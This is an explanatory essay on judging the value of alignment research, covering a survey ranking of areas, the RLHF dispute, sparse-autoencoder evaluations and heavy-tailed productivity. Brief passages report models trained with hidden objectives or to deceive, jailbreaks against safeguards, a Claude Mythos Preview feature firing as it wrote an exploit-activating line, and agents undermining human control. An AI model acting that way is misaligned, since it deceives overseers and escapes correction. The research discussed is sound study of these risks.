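|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
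| Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Controlling untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows) | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |

The first four rows list the top four areas. Testing and monitoring generally ranked high, and respondents agreed about them most. They disagreed more about how to build safety mechanisms, especially in hardware and infrastructure. Traditional machine-learning theory ranked near the bottom.

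This ranking reflects expected value, judged before anyone has done the research, and it depends heavily on how the survey defined value. An area that needs ten years or $100 million will score badly on tractability even if it is the most important on the list. The ranking is a reasonable way to advise someone with $10 million to spend, but not a fair way to compare practical testing with long-term theory.

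The exact order also depends on very few people. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas with fewer than three ratings on either question, but many of the rest had only three or four. If one of the three people who gave the top area a 5 for importance had given it a 3, the area would have fallen to sixth place. Different people rated different areas, so a high score may reflect generous raters. The survey also recruited mainly people who had written important papers in each area and encouraged them to rate only what they knew. Respondents may therefore have been judging their own specialities, and because their answers were anonymous, there was no way to check. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable, as one would expect from people rating research they had chosen to do.

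The survey can't show whether a few areas account for most of the value, because its scale does not allow large differences. Promise scores can range only from 1 to 25, and the area in first place scored just 25% more than the one in fifteenth. Sempere's researchers could enter any ratio and produced differences of many millions. The subject matter explains part of that contrast, but much of it comes from the form of the question. Someone could therefore get experts to support either view of how evenly research value is spread by choosing between a five-point scale and ratios.

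### Agreement and accuracy

All three studies measure what experts think, and none of them checks whether the experts are right. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only under certain conditions. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two researchers identify it with the same probability *p*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

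$$a=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

On these assumptions, the 53% agreement before discussion corresponds to researchers being right 62% of the time, and the 68% agreement on strongly confident judgements corresponds to their being right 80% of the time. But researchers who were right only 20% of the time would also agree 68% of the time, so the agreement figures alone can't rule out that possibility.

The assumption of independence is doubtful too. All ten of Baig and colleagues' researchers came from MATS or Constellation, a research centre for AI safety, and they probably share some habits of judgement. They tended to prefer proposals that AI models rated as more novel and less practical, and their preferences were only weakly related to the models' ratings of importance. The researchers may have recognised importance that the models' ratings didn't reflect. But if they all overvalued novelty, they could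 often agree and still be wrong.

A field whose experts rarely agree might still contain an excellent judge of research, but measuring agreement might not identify that person. If one researcher were always right and all the others were right 53% of the time, that researcher would agree with each of the others 53% of the time, and the others would agree with one another about 50% of the time. It would take thousands of comparisons to detect that difference.

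Some tests of research judgement use another standard. *TastyBench* ranks 38 reinforcement learning papers by citations per month after publication, and checks whether a model puts them in the same order. Citations have the advantage of recording what people did with the papers, but using them still means relying on researchers' opinions, just those of a different group.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) uses results instead. An AI model or a human expert gets a problem in AI research, designs a series of experiments and draws conclusions from them, while the same coding agent carries out the experiments for everyone. *TasteVal* measures how much computing the experiments need to reach a given score, so nobody has to agree about whose ideas were better. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts on eight problems (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

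A model can evidently choose experiments well by this measure, even though models predict researchers' preferences badly. These results don't contradict each other, because the two tests covered different skills and different models. Sherburn counts the ability to pick interesting problems as part of research taste, but *TasteVal* doesn't test it because it gives every participant the same problem. Funders mostly decide which problems are worth solving, and alignment researchers have no agreed score for that skill.

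Researchers could still check some of their judgements against results. A funder could ask several researchers to rate a set of proposals, pay for a random selection regardless of rating, and see whether the highly rated projects revealed more about present models. Baig and colleagues' proposals would suit such a trial fairly well, because the researchers judged them as ideas for projects that two people could do in about four months.

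## Two disputed cases: RLHF and sparse autoencoders

Experts can disagree about a contribution even after years of results. RLHF is one of the most widely adopted products of alignment research. Some alignment researchers regard it as a necessary first step, while others think it helped start a race they had hoped to prevent. Opinion on sparse autoencoders, a method for finding readable features inside a model, has shifted because researchers tested them.

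### How RLHF works

A language model that has only learned to predict text does not reliably follow instructions. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF uses those preferences to train the model:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same request, and people pick the better one.
2. Researchers train a second model, the *reward model*, to give answers scores that predict people's choices.
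3. They use reinforcement learning to train the original model to write answers that score highly.

Developers usually begin with *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to imitate examples of good answers. Much of the dispute is about how much RLHF adds to that.

The reward model typically turns the scores *r* of two answers into a prediction with this formula:

$$P(A\text{ preferred to }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

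Equal scores predict an even split, and a lead of 2 points predicts that people will prefer A 88% of the time. Once the scores fit the human choices reasonably well, the reward model can score far more answers than people could read.

It is still only an approximation of human judgement. If the training pushes too hard for high scores, the model will produce answers that the reward model rates highly and people dislike. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise

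$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where *π* is the model in training, *π*<sub>0</sub> is the starting model, KL measures how much their answers differ, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. The best solution multiplies each answer's original probability by *e*<sup>*r*/*β*</sup> and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives answers A and B equally often, and A scores 2 points more. With *β* = 1, the trained model gives A 88% of the time. With *β* = 0.5 it gives A 98% of the time, which is an improvement only if the reward model was right about A.

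### Who developed it

Paul Christiano describes the early history of RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had written about the idea in 2015. When he joined OpenAI in 2017, he considered a version with computer-generated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use feedback from people. The resulting paper applied the method to agents learning simple behaviours in toy environments. Alec Radford helped him try it on a language model, without much success.

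Geoffrey Irving, who arrived in mid-2017, was more convinced that language models were the right place to use RLHF. He started a larger team, which completed its first project using it on language models in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over and the team improved the method in a paper on summarising text. Ryan Lowe then led the effort to use the method in products, which produced InstructGPT. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, used techniques from InstructGPT and much of the code of WebGPT, a web-browsing model from a team under John Schulman. DeepMind and Anthropic built similar assistants.

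Even if RLHF was valuable, it is unclear how much credit Christiano deserves. He had the idea early and led some of the work, but other people made it practical for language models and turned it into a product.

His defence of the research rests on three main premises: that RLHF was a necessary step towards better ways of overseeing AI, that ChatGPT would have had a similar effect without it, and that slower progress at the time would have meant faster progress later.

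### A step towards better oversight

Christiano never expected RLHF to be enough. It depends on people recognising good outputs, so it can fail when they can't, for instance when a long computer program contains a well-hidden flaw. He called it a "basic solution" that would make harder problems easier to work on, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF* repeats that description. The harder work he had in mind included debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and recursive reward modelling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. Both involve training a model on expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought this impractical.

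He also argued that building the simple version would show which of the predicted failures happened. People rarely work on fixing a method that nobody has implemented.

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, disputes this in *What just happened?* (2026), a history of alignment work at AI companies. He argues that, to a first approximation, the promised next step never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled oversight research at OpenAI, and neither got very far. In his view, Anthropic handed more and more of the checking to AI models, beginning with Constitutional AI, instead of finding principled ways for people to verify what models do. He thinks the papers leading up to InstructGPT differ little from the work a far-sighted researcher would have done purely to make AI more capable.

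Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended Christiano's order of work in the comments. He argued that without results from plain RLHF for comparison, researchers who went straight to debate could not have told whether any apparent improvement came from the debate or just from the human labels.

In a 2023 reply to critics, Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up ideas had not worked well on GPT-3 and seemed to have started working only on later models. This weakens the premise more than Ngo's history does. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Alignment researchers could therefore have left RLHF until someone else developed it, and spent the time on something that worked at a smaller scale. RLHF may still have been a necessary step, but on this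 account the early start achieved less than he had hoped.

Evidence could largely settle whether the later oversight work arrived, once people agree on what counts. If AI feedback is enough, it arrived in 2022 with Constitutional AI, but if the standard is scalable oversight in production at a leading company, there was still no documented case in 2026. Researchers could also test the methods directly by having people judge answers to difficult questions whose solutions are known, with and without AI help. A good result would show that the methods work, but not that they depended on doing RLHF in 2017.

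### ChatGPT without RLHF

Christiano wrote in 2023 that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line" because imitation worked nearly as well. He thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations. He thought it succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users and made it easy to try, and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become.

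Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He regarded RLHF as roughly the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and gave it at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact. He argued that good example conversations would have been much harder to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over what the chatbot said, when controversial remarks had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots.

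The closest thing to a direct comparison is between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which had supervised fine-tuning, and text-davinci-003, which had RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. The comparison is imperfect because text-davinci-002 was fine-tuned on outputs that human reviewers had rated highly, so it had also learned from human feedback. The two models may also have had different training data. Another commenter pointed out that average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor measure of how a chatbot behaves when hostile users try to provoke it, which is what a company worries about before a release.

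Habryka and Ngo both cite Sydney, the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in early 2023, as an example of a chatbot without RLHF. It behaved so erratically that Habryka called it "economically unviable". But Habryka was guessing about its training as an outsider, and one commenter noticed that Sydney repeated itself in a way that other models without RLHF did not. Sydney may have behaved erratically just because Microsoft trained it badly.

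Ngo also relies on a result from OpenAI's announcement of InstructGPT. The company's human raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. It is hard to call RLHF unimportant if it can make up for a hundredfold difference in size.

This result is weaker evidence against Christiano than it looks. He was comparing RLHF with supervised fine-tuning. Ngo says the larger model had supervised fine-tuning, but OpenAI calls it only GPT-3 in its sentence on the result. If it was ordinary GPT-3, the raters were comparing a model trained to follow instructions with one that was not. InstructGPT was trained on supervised examples as well as with RLHF, so the result would not show how much RLHF added.

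Beth Barnes also objected that InstructGPT was probably overfitted to the raters, because it had learned from raters' preferences. Ngo at first thought this made little difference to his argument, but when a commenter pressed him, he conceded that it could plausibly greatly reduce the hundredfold figure.

Researchers could settle the technical part of this dispute with an experiment. They could take one base model, spend the same amount on supervised fine-tuning and on RLHF, and let ordinary and hostile users try both versions. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but no experiment can show whether a somewhat worse chatbot would have done the same.

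It also cannot show who else would have used RLHF, or when. Christiano thought Schulman's team would have used RLHF anyway or found something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was partly motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if colleagues had argued forcefully against it. He also said the only other lab with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people had gone. That is some evidence that RLHF would have come later without alignment researchers, but it does not show how much later.

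### Whether faster progress was harmful

Christiano argues that even if RLHF sped up AI, much of the harm would cancel out, because without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer and invested less, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake. AI researchers call the potential left unused in the meantime an *overhang*. He also expects most of the useful safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous, so the length of that period matters.

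A made-up example shows what is at stake:

| | Nearly dangerous systems arrive | Systems able to take over arrive | Years from 2023 to the first date | Years between the two dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower progress now | 2032 | 2033 | 9 | 1 |
| Faster progress now | 2030 | 2032 | 7 | 2 |

With faster progress, researchers lose two early years and gain one late year. This is better if one year with nearly dangerous systems is more useful than two years without them. If faster progress did not lengthen the late period, researchers would only lose time.

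Ngo doubts that faster progress now would slow progress later. In the simplest model, earlier work lets people do more later, and Christiano has argued that AI will gradually accelerate AI research, which would make early progress compound. An overhang argument works only if something else limits later progress. Ngo complains that people in AI safety have found reasons to push forward one possible limiting factor after another, including algorithms, investment and public understanding.

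The most plausible remaining limit is the supply of computer chips. But AI has attracted enormous capital and accounted for 39% of real US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Many people in AI safety, including Christiano, also take seriously the possibility that AI systems will soon improve their own software very quickly without more chips. Ngo doubts this, but argues that people who expect it can no longer justify their earlier work by the need to use up spare hardware.

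Some commenters defended the overhang argument, arguing that even if AI systems rapidly improved their own software, they would do it more slowly with fewer chips, so it might still be better for this to happen early. One reply was that if self-improvement starts before the spare hardware has run out, it will probably coincide with the steepest growth in chip investment, which would be about the worst possible timing. Marks, who found most of Christiano's arguments solid in retrospect, thought the ones about overhangs were bad or half-baked.

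Researchers can check parts of this, such as how fast chip production grows and how much AI speeds up AI research. The rest depends on how the final period goes and what people manage to do with it, which nobody will know in advance. This question affects RLHF's place in a ranking more than any other, because the answer determines whether a large effect on AI progress counts for or against the method.

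### How large the effect was

Christiano and Habryka put numbers on their disagreement about ChatGPT. Habryka credited it with about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, out of a 2023 total that he guessed was between $200 billion and $500 billion. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AI that matches people across the board by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected more of the extra money to go directly into building such systems and saw some chance that competition between Google and Microsoft would make the effect much larger.

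Christiano had first objected that so large an effect from one product could not be right, since GPT-3, Google's decisions and many other things also influenced investment, and the effects would add up to far more than the total variation. He then corrected himself. When causes are independent, their variances add up, not their sizes. A hundred independent causes that each typically move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a combined standard deviation of

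$$\sqrt{100\times(\$10\text{ billion})^2}=\$100\text{ billion}$$

The individual effects add up to $1,000 billion, ten times as much. So someone who correctly estimated the effect of each of a hundred breakthroughs could easily credit them together with far more change than occurred.

Christiano guessed that his own involvement in RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by even less, perhaps a few days. He also guessed that he was among the 100 people who had accelerated AI the most, but not the top 10.

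Ngo is concerned with alignment researchers as a group, and he describes their influence at three companies:

- At OpenAI, Amodei pushed to build much larger language models, partly on the grounds that safety research needed them. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed this and Irving supported it.
- At DeepMind, senior researchers had paid little attention to language models until Irving arrived from OpenAI. He helped start the company's first large one, Gopher, and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, later said that "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".
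- At Anthropic, which Amodei went on to lead, the first paper described building a general assistant in order to have something to align.

Researchers at each company could say that somebody else would build such systems anyway, like the ten people in Sempere's example who each release the same model. But that other person was most likely an alignment researcher at one of the other two companies. A commenter who thought Ngo overstated his case still put the group's total effect at up to two to four years. That is compatible with Christiano's estimate of a few days, which covers only one person's effect.

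*What just happened?* is one participant's account and relies partly on memory. One of its accusations was that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how models improve with size. Ngo withdrew this accusation after readers produced evidence that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months.

He also says he is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he doubts anyone can estimate such effects reliably. His main charge is that researchers talked themselves into work they already wanted to do. Some commenters replied that he still has to compare costs and benefits. The people he criticises had accepted that acceleration might be harmful, and thought the good they did would outweigh the harm.

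Marks similarly asked for a more careful account of the benefits. He argued that AI systems could have turned out much worse. Today's models mostly don't cause the havoc they could, they write out much of their reasoning in words that people can monitor, and they can help with tasks whose results are hard to check. He attributed much of this to developers having built AI from language models. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but thought most of them were luck.

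An exchange about Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders and a frequent critic of Christiano's approach, shows how *ex ante* and *ex post* judgements can differ. When a commenter mentioned that Yudkowsky had admired the early RLHF work, Ngo said this might move him towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that only looked bad in hindsight. Another commenter explained that Yudkowsky had praised the later paper on summarising text. He particularly liked that the team had predicted the method would break down if optimised too hard, and had then measured how much optimisation it could withstand. That measurement could remain valuable even if RLHF did more harm than good.

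Christiano has become more worried since 2023. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he puts the risk of catastrophically and irreversibly losing control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. One reason is that companies use reinforcement learning to train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to undermine human control. He does not blame RLHF for this, and companies also use reinforcement learning with rewards that don't come from people. But researchers still haven't solved the problem he had hoped RLHF would help them solve, and he thinks there may be little time left.

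### What people hoped for from sparse autoencoders

As a language model processes text, it turns each piece into a long list of numbers called *activations*. A single number in the list rarely corresponds to a single idea. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the list as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

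Here *x* is the list of activations, *d*<sub>i</sub> is the pattern for feature *i*, *f*<sub>i</sub> is how strongly that feature is present, and *b* is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most of the *f*<sub>i</sub> at zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to work out what it represents. One feature might respond to French and another to requests for medical advice.

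The most ambitious hope was that these features would be the concepts the model uses, so that people could find out fairly directly what it was doing. This would have helped with nearly everything else in interpretability, including detecting deception. Researchers developed many versions of the method and applied it to some of the most advanced models.

The features were hard to evaluate because nobody had a list of a model's true concepts to compare them with. Researchers could see that the features were far more orderly than chance would produce, but that many had no clear meaning.

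### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a more practical test. They reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would eventually help with ambitious tasks, they should already make some useful task easier than existing methods do.

The task was to detect users' harmful intent, including when they disguised the request with a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards. The existing method was a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. The team trained both methods on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected this to favour sparse autoencoders, because a detector using only a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns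 in the training examples.

| Method | On familiar kinds of examples | On new kinds of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One feature from a sparse autoencoder | Much worse, even on the training examples | Much worse |
| About 20 features | Good | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder was discarding relevant information.

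The method did help in one way, by revealing that harmful and harmless examples in the training data differed in irrelevant formatting. The team then removed those differences. This made the comparison slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders, because the linear probe also benefited from the cleaner data.

Smith and colleagues would not have changed course because of a single task, but other groups were getting similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that the method sometimes beat simple alternatives on individual datasets but did not consistently improve on them. The same team recalled in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, but promising results kept disappearing whenever they looked hard for a better method to compare with. Smith and colleagues made basic research on the method a lower priority and turned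 to other work, including studying models deliberately trained to deceive. They speculated that the field had invested too much in sparse autoencoders, but did not consider them useless.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later supplied the missing list of true features by using artificial data whose features the researchers knew in advance. Sparse autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Real models may represent concepts differently from artificial data, so the percentage may not carry over, but it is a poor result on the task the method was meant to perform.

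### Evidence in their favour

Sparse autoencoders have looked more useful for exploring a model when nobody knows what to look for. Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder does not need labelled examples of what it should detect. In a 2025 exercise, four teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team that could only chat with the model failed. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, except for one that was not allowed to and searched the training data instead. Sparse autoencoders were therefore helpful but not necessary.

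More recent evidence comes from released models. A commenter on Ngo's history pointed to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes an internal feature for concealed or deceptive actions. The feature was active while the model wrote the configuration line that activated an exploit. Such evidence could be very valuable to someone investigating an incident, but one example does not show how often the feature misses deception or raises a false alarm.

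Another commenter was willing to bet $90 against $10 that people will eventually agree that no technique of this period came close to tracking deception reliably. The proposed judge would decide in 30 years.

### A ranking in 2024 and a ranking now

Nobody seems to have published a ranking of interpretability methods in 2024 to compare with a current one, but an example with made-up numbers can show how the order could change. Suppose that an evaluator in 2024 gave sparse autoencoders a 10% chance of transforming the field, which would be worth 1,000 units. If they didn't, the evaluator valued them at 20 units as a tool for exploration. Linear probes were worth a reliable 50 units. After the negative results, the evaluator lowered the chance that sparse autoencoders would transform the field to 1%.

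| | Expected value in 2024 | Expected value now |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | 118 | 30 |
| Linear probes | 50 | 50 |

Sparse autoencoders fall from first place to second, although neither method has changed. Most of their estimated value in 2024 depended on an outcome that had not happened, so modest new evidence was enough to reverse the order.

The order could change again. Smith and colleagues warn that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that someone will fix. They note that a newer version, the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, had already made substantial progress on some of the known problems.

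The negative results were contributions too, since they let researchers move to more promising work. But several teams reached similar conclusions at about the same time, so each team's counterfactual value may be small even if the results together saved the field years of effort.

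## What a heavy tail is and what other fields show

Even a full assessment of RLHF and sparse autoencoders would not show how unequal contributions are in general. Researchers have measured inequality of output in many other kinds of work, from physics to mail delivery, and their results depend heavily on what they counted and whom they compared.

### Two meanings of "heavy-tailed"

People usually call a distribution heavy-tailed when a small top fraction holds a large share of the total. Mathematicians often mean something else. In the definition that Daniel and Todd use, one picks a threshold *x*, looks only at the people above it, and asks how far above it they are on average:

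$$\mathbb{E}[X-x\mid X>x]$$

A distribution is heavy-tailed if, beyond some point, the average amount by which values above a threshold exceed it keeps growing as the threshold rises. Wealth is heavy-tailed, so as more people enter a room, each new richest person tends to break the record by a larger margin, while the margins for height, which is light-tailed, tend to shrink. An exponential distribution is exactly on the border because this average stays constant.

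This definition does not settle how much the top few hold. The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, is always heavy-tailed in the mathematical sense. The share of its total that belongs to the top 1% is

$$\Phi(\sigma-2.326)$$

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the logarithm and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given point. The top 1% of people begin 2.326 standard deviations above the middle of the curve. Counting units of output instead of people gives more weight to productive people, which moves the whole curve up by *σ* standard deviations. The cutoff is then only 2.326 − *σ* above the middle.

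| *σ* | Output of someone one standard deviation above the median | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times the median | 1.3% |
| 0.32 | 1.4 times | 2% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 9% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 37% |
| 3 | 20 times | 75% |

The right half of an ordinary bell curve is light-tailed, yet its top 1% hold 3.6% of the total, more than in the first two rows. A commenter on Daniel and Todd's review made this point with simulated figures. The commenter kept seeing people argue that impact must be log-normal because many factors multiply, that log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed, and that attracting the top 1% is therefore vital. The last step fails when *σ* is small. Daniel largely agreed, and the review recommends asking how heavy a tail is instead of whether it is heavy.

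### Power laws and log-normals

The other distribution that people often mention is the power law, in which the proportion of people above *x* is proportional to *x*<sup>−*α*</sup>. If *α* is greater than 1, the top fraction *q* holds

$$q^{\,1-1/\alpha}$$

of the total. With *α* = 1.2, for example, the top 1% hold 46%.

Power laws and log-normals can look almost identical in data. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line and a log-normal is a curve, but the curve can bend so gently that it looks straight over the whole observed range. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, re-examined 24 data sets that earlier papers had described as power laws. They could rule out a power law for seven. For all but one of the rest, some other distribution fitted about as well. They could rule out a log-normal for only one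 data set, on internet connections, and concluded that no test is likely to separate the two without an extremely large sample.

Whether a distribution is log-normal or a power law matters little for describing the data but a great deal for predicting rare cases. Suppose both give the top 1% of people 37% of the total. The top one in a million would hold about 0.3% under the log-normal and about 5% under the power law. Daniel and Todd therefore doubt that even perfect measurements of everyone in a community of a few thousand people would reveal much about a one-in-a-million member.

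Even with the right family of distributions, estimates of the top share can differ widely. An analyst used two standard software packages to fit power laws to the number of weeks authors had spent on the *New York Times* fiction bestseller list. One package gave *α* = 1.08 and the other 1.20. The analyst called the results similar, but the first implies that the top 1% of authors account for 71% of the weeks, and the second implies 46%.

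### How unequal output is in other fields

Daniel and Todd searched several bodies of research for measurements of individual output. They describe their review as shallow, and many of its figures come from fitted curves instead of raw counts, so the table below is a rough guide.

| What was counted, and among whom | Share of the top 1% | 99th percentile compared with the median |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' equity, companies funded by Y Combinator | Over 80% | – |
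| Weeks on the bestseller list, authors with at least six | 46% | 26 times |
| Citations of papers in *Nature*, scientists with roughly above-average citations there | 26% | 16 times |
| Citations over a career, scientists with long careers | 7.2% | 7.5 times |
| Papers over a career, the same scientists | 4.0% | 3.8 times |
| Output in jobs of medium complexity, such as cook | 3.7% | 1.7 times |
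| Output in simple jobs, such as mail carrier | 3.0% | 1.4 times |

The shares of output given for the top 1% in ordinary jobs seem to be twice as high as they should be. If a cook at the 99th percentile produces only 1.7 times as much as the median cook, the top 1% of cooks can't produce 3.7% of the total. The bell curves that Daniel and Todd used imply about 1.8% for cooks and 1.5% for mail carriers. The correction strengthens their main point, that the top 1%'s share varies enormously with the type of work. It can be less than 2% or more than 80%.

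Citations in science are less concentrated than people who talk about a few geniuses might expect. The top 1% of scientists with long careers receive about 7% of the citations.

A top share also depends on the group being measured, so it needs to come with a description of that group. The two rows on citations differ by a factor of more than three, partly because they cover different scientists and journals. Daniel and Todd noticed that inequality is often greater within more select groups, though they don't know how general this is. The 46% for authors would change if the group included everyone who had ever published a novel.

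### Why some output is so unequal

One explanation is that output depends on several abilities multiplied together. The physicist William Shockley suggested in 1957 that publishing a paper requires eight abilities, including finding a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop, and persisting through revisions. Someone who is 25% better than a colleague at all eight would publish 1.25<sup>8</sup>, or about six, times as much. If the abilities were added instead, that person would publish only 25% more.

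Multiplying factors has a large effect only when there are many of them or when people differ greatly in them. The commenter with the simulations multiplied two independent abilities, each varying as much as IQ scores (a standard deviation of 15 around an average of 100), and found that the top 1% produced only 1.6% of the total. By the formula above, the top 1% would produce about 3% with ten such abilities and 10% with about fifty. However, people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. If the ten abilities were perfectly correlated, the top 1% would produce about 20%.

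Psychologists disagree about whether abilities multiply together to determine performance. A 2017 meta-analysis that Daniel and Todd cite found that adding abilities predicts job performance better than multiplying them, but most of that evidence comes from ordinary jobs rather than research jobs.

A chain of steps that must all succeed has a similar effect. Economists call this an O-ring process, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Suppose a project has ten steps. Someone who completes each step correctly 95% of the time will finish 60% of such projects, while someone who completes each step correctly 80% of the time will finish 11%, less than a fifth as many.

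How far output can spread matters too. A cook can feed only so many people, but any number of people can read the same book or use the same theorem. Another commenter thought that this, not complexity, was the main difference between the unequal and the equal jobs in the review.

In winner-takes-most markets, where everyone can use the best version, a small difference in quality can lead to a huge difference in sales. Almost nobody buys the tenth-best economics textbook, even if it is nearly as good as the best. Early success can also attract resources and attention that make later success easier, as it does with citations.

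Finally, luck alone is enough. A lottery produces extremely unequal winnings among people who did exactly the same thing.

*Cumulative Advantage* (Aguinis, O'Boyle and colleagues, 2016) examines the conditions under which these extremes occur. It uses 229 data sets on the output of researchers, entertainers, politicians, athletes and other workers, with 633,876 observations in all. It fits a power law to each data set and tests whether five features of the work are associated with a heavier tail. In the table, a positive correlation means that the feature went with a heavier tail.

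| Feature of the work | Correlation with a heavier tail |
|---|---|
| Past success makes further output cheaper | 0.28 |
| A few people can take resources that others need | 0.31 |
| Workers decide how to do the job | 0.22 |
| The job is complex | 0.07 (not statistically significant) |
| Output has a low ceiling | −0.23 |

Their data on 219 call-centre workers show the effect of a ceiling. Time limits how many calls a worker can make in an hour. Calls per hour roughly followed a bell curve, and the busiest worker made about twice as many as the average. Revenue per hour had no obvious limit, and the best worker brought in 4.6 times the average. Both measures covered the same people doing the same job, so much of the difference in inequality came from the choice of measure.

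The correlations are fairly weak, and even the largest explains only about 10% of the variation in how heavy the tails are. The first two features are also so strongly correlated with each other (0.79) that their effects are hard to tell apart. Daniel and Todd also have doubts about the method, because Aguinis and colleagues fitted power laws to everything, including some data that look log-normal. The correlations give reasonable support to the idea that the structure of a job affects inequality, but they can't be used to predict the top share in a new field.

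### Unequal results from equal prospects

A lottery also shows that outcomes can be very unequal even when everyone's prospects were the same. Suppose 10,000 people each buy one ticket for a single prize. They all have the same expected winnings before the draw, so nobody could gain by searching for the most promising ticket holder, but one person ends up with the whole prize.

Now suppose that half the people buy one ticket and the other half buy three. The number of tickets predicts winnings, but the best prediction for anyone is only three times the prediction for anyone else. Finding something that predicts success therefore does not show that the *predictions* are very unequal. Daniel and Todd express this with a simple model in which output *Y* is a measurable factor *X* multiplied by an independent factor *L* that nobody can measure:

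$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X]=X\,\mathbb{E}[L]$$

The average of *L* is the same for everyone, so predicted output is exactly as unequal as *X*. If *X* is intelligence and follows a bell curve, predicted output does too, even if luck makes actual output extremely unequal.

The log-normal formula can show how much of the inequality in output is predictable. Suppose output is log-normal with *σ* = 2, so the top 1% of people produce 37% of the total, and selectors give each person a score that has correlation *ρ* with the logarithm of output. If the score and the logarithm jointly follow a bell curve, the 1% of people with the highest scores will on average produce Φ(*ρσ* − 2.326) of the total.

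| Correlation of the score with log output | Expected share of the 1% with the highest scores |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 0.75 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.25 | 3% |
| 0 | 1% |

A correlation of 0.5 would be respectable for a selection test, and the people selected would produce nine times their proportional share. But most of the extreme inequality in the results would be impossible to predict at the time of selection.

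Uncertainty about the size of the tail is a reason to expect some inequality. If a funder thinks it equally likely that the most promising 1% will produce 37% of the total or 2%, and expects the same total either way, the best estimate of that share is about 20%. *How much do people differ in productivity?*, Todd's summary of the review for 80,000 Hours, recommends guessing that a tail is heavy when in doubt, but guessing a less heavy tail as the doubt increases.

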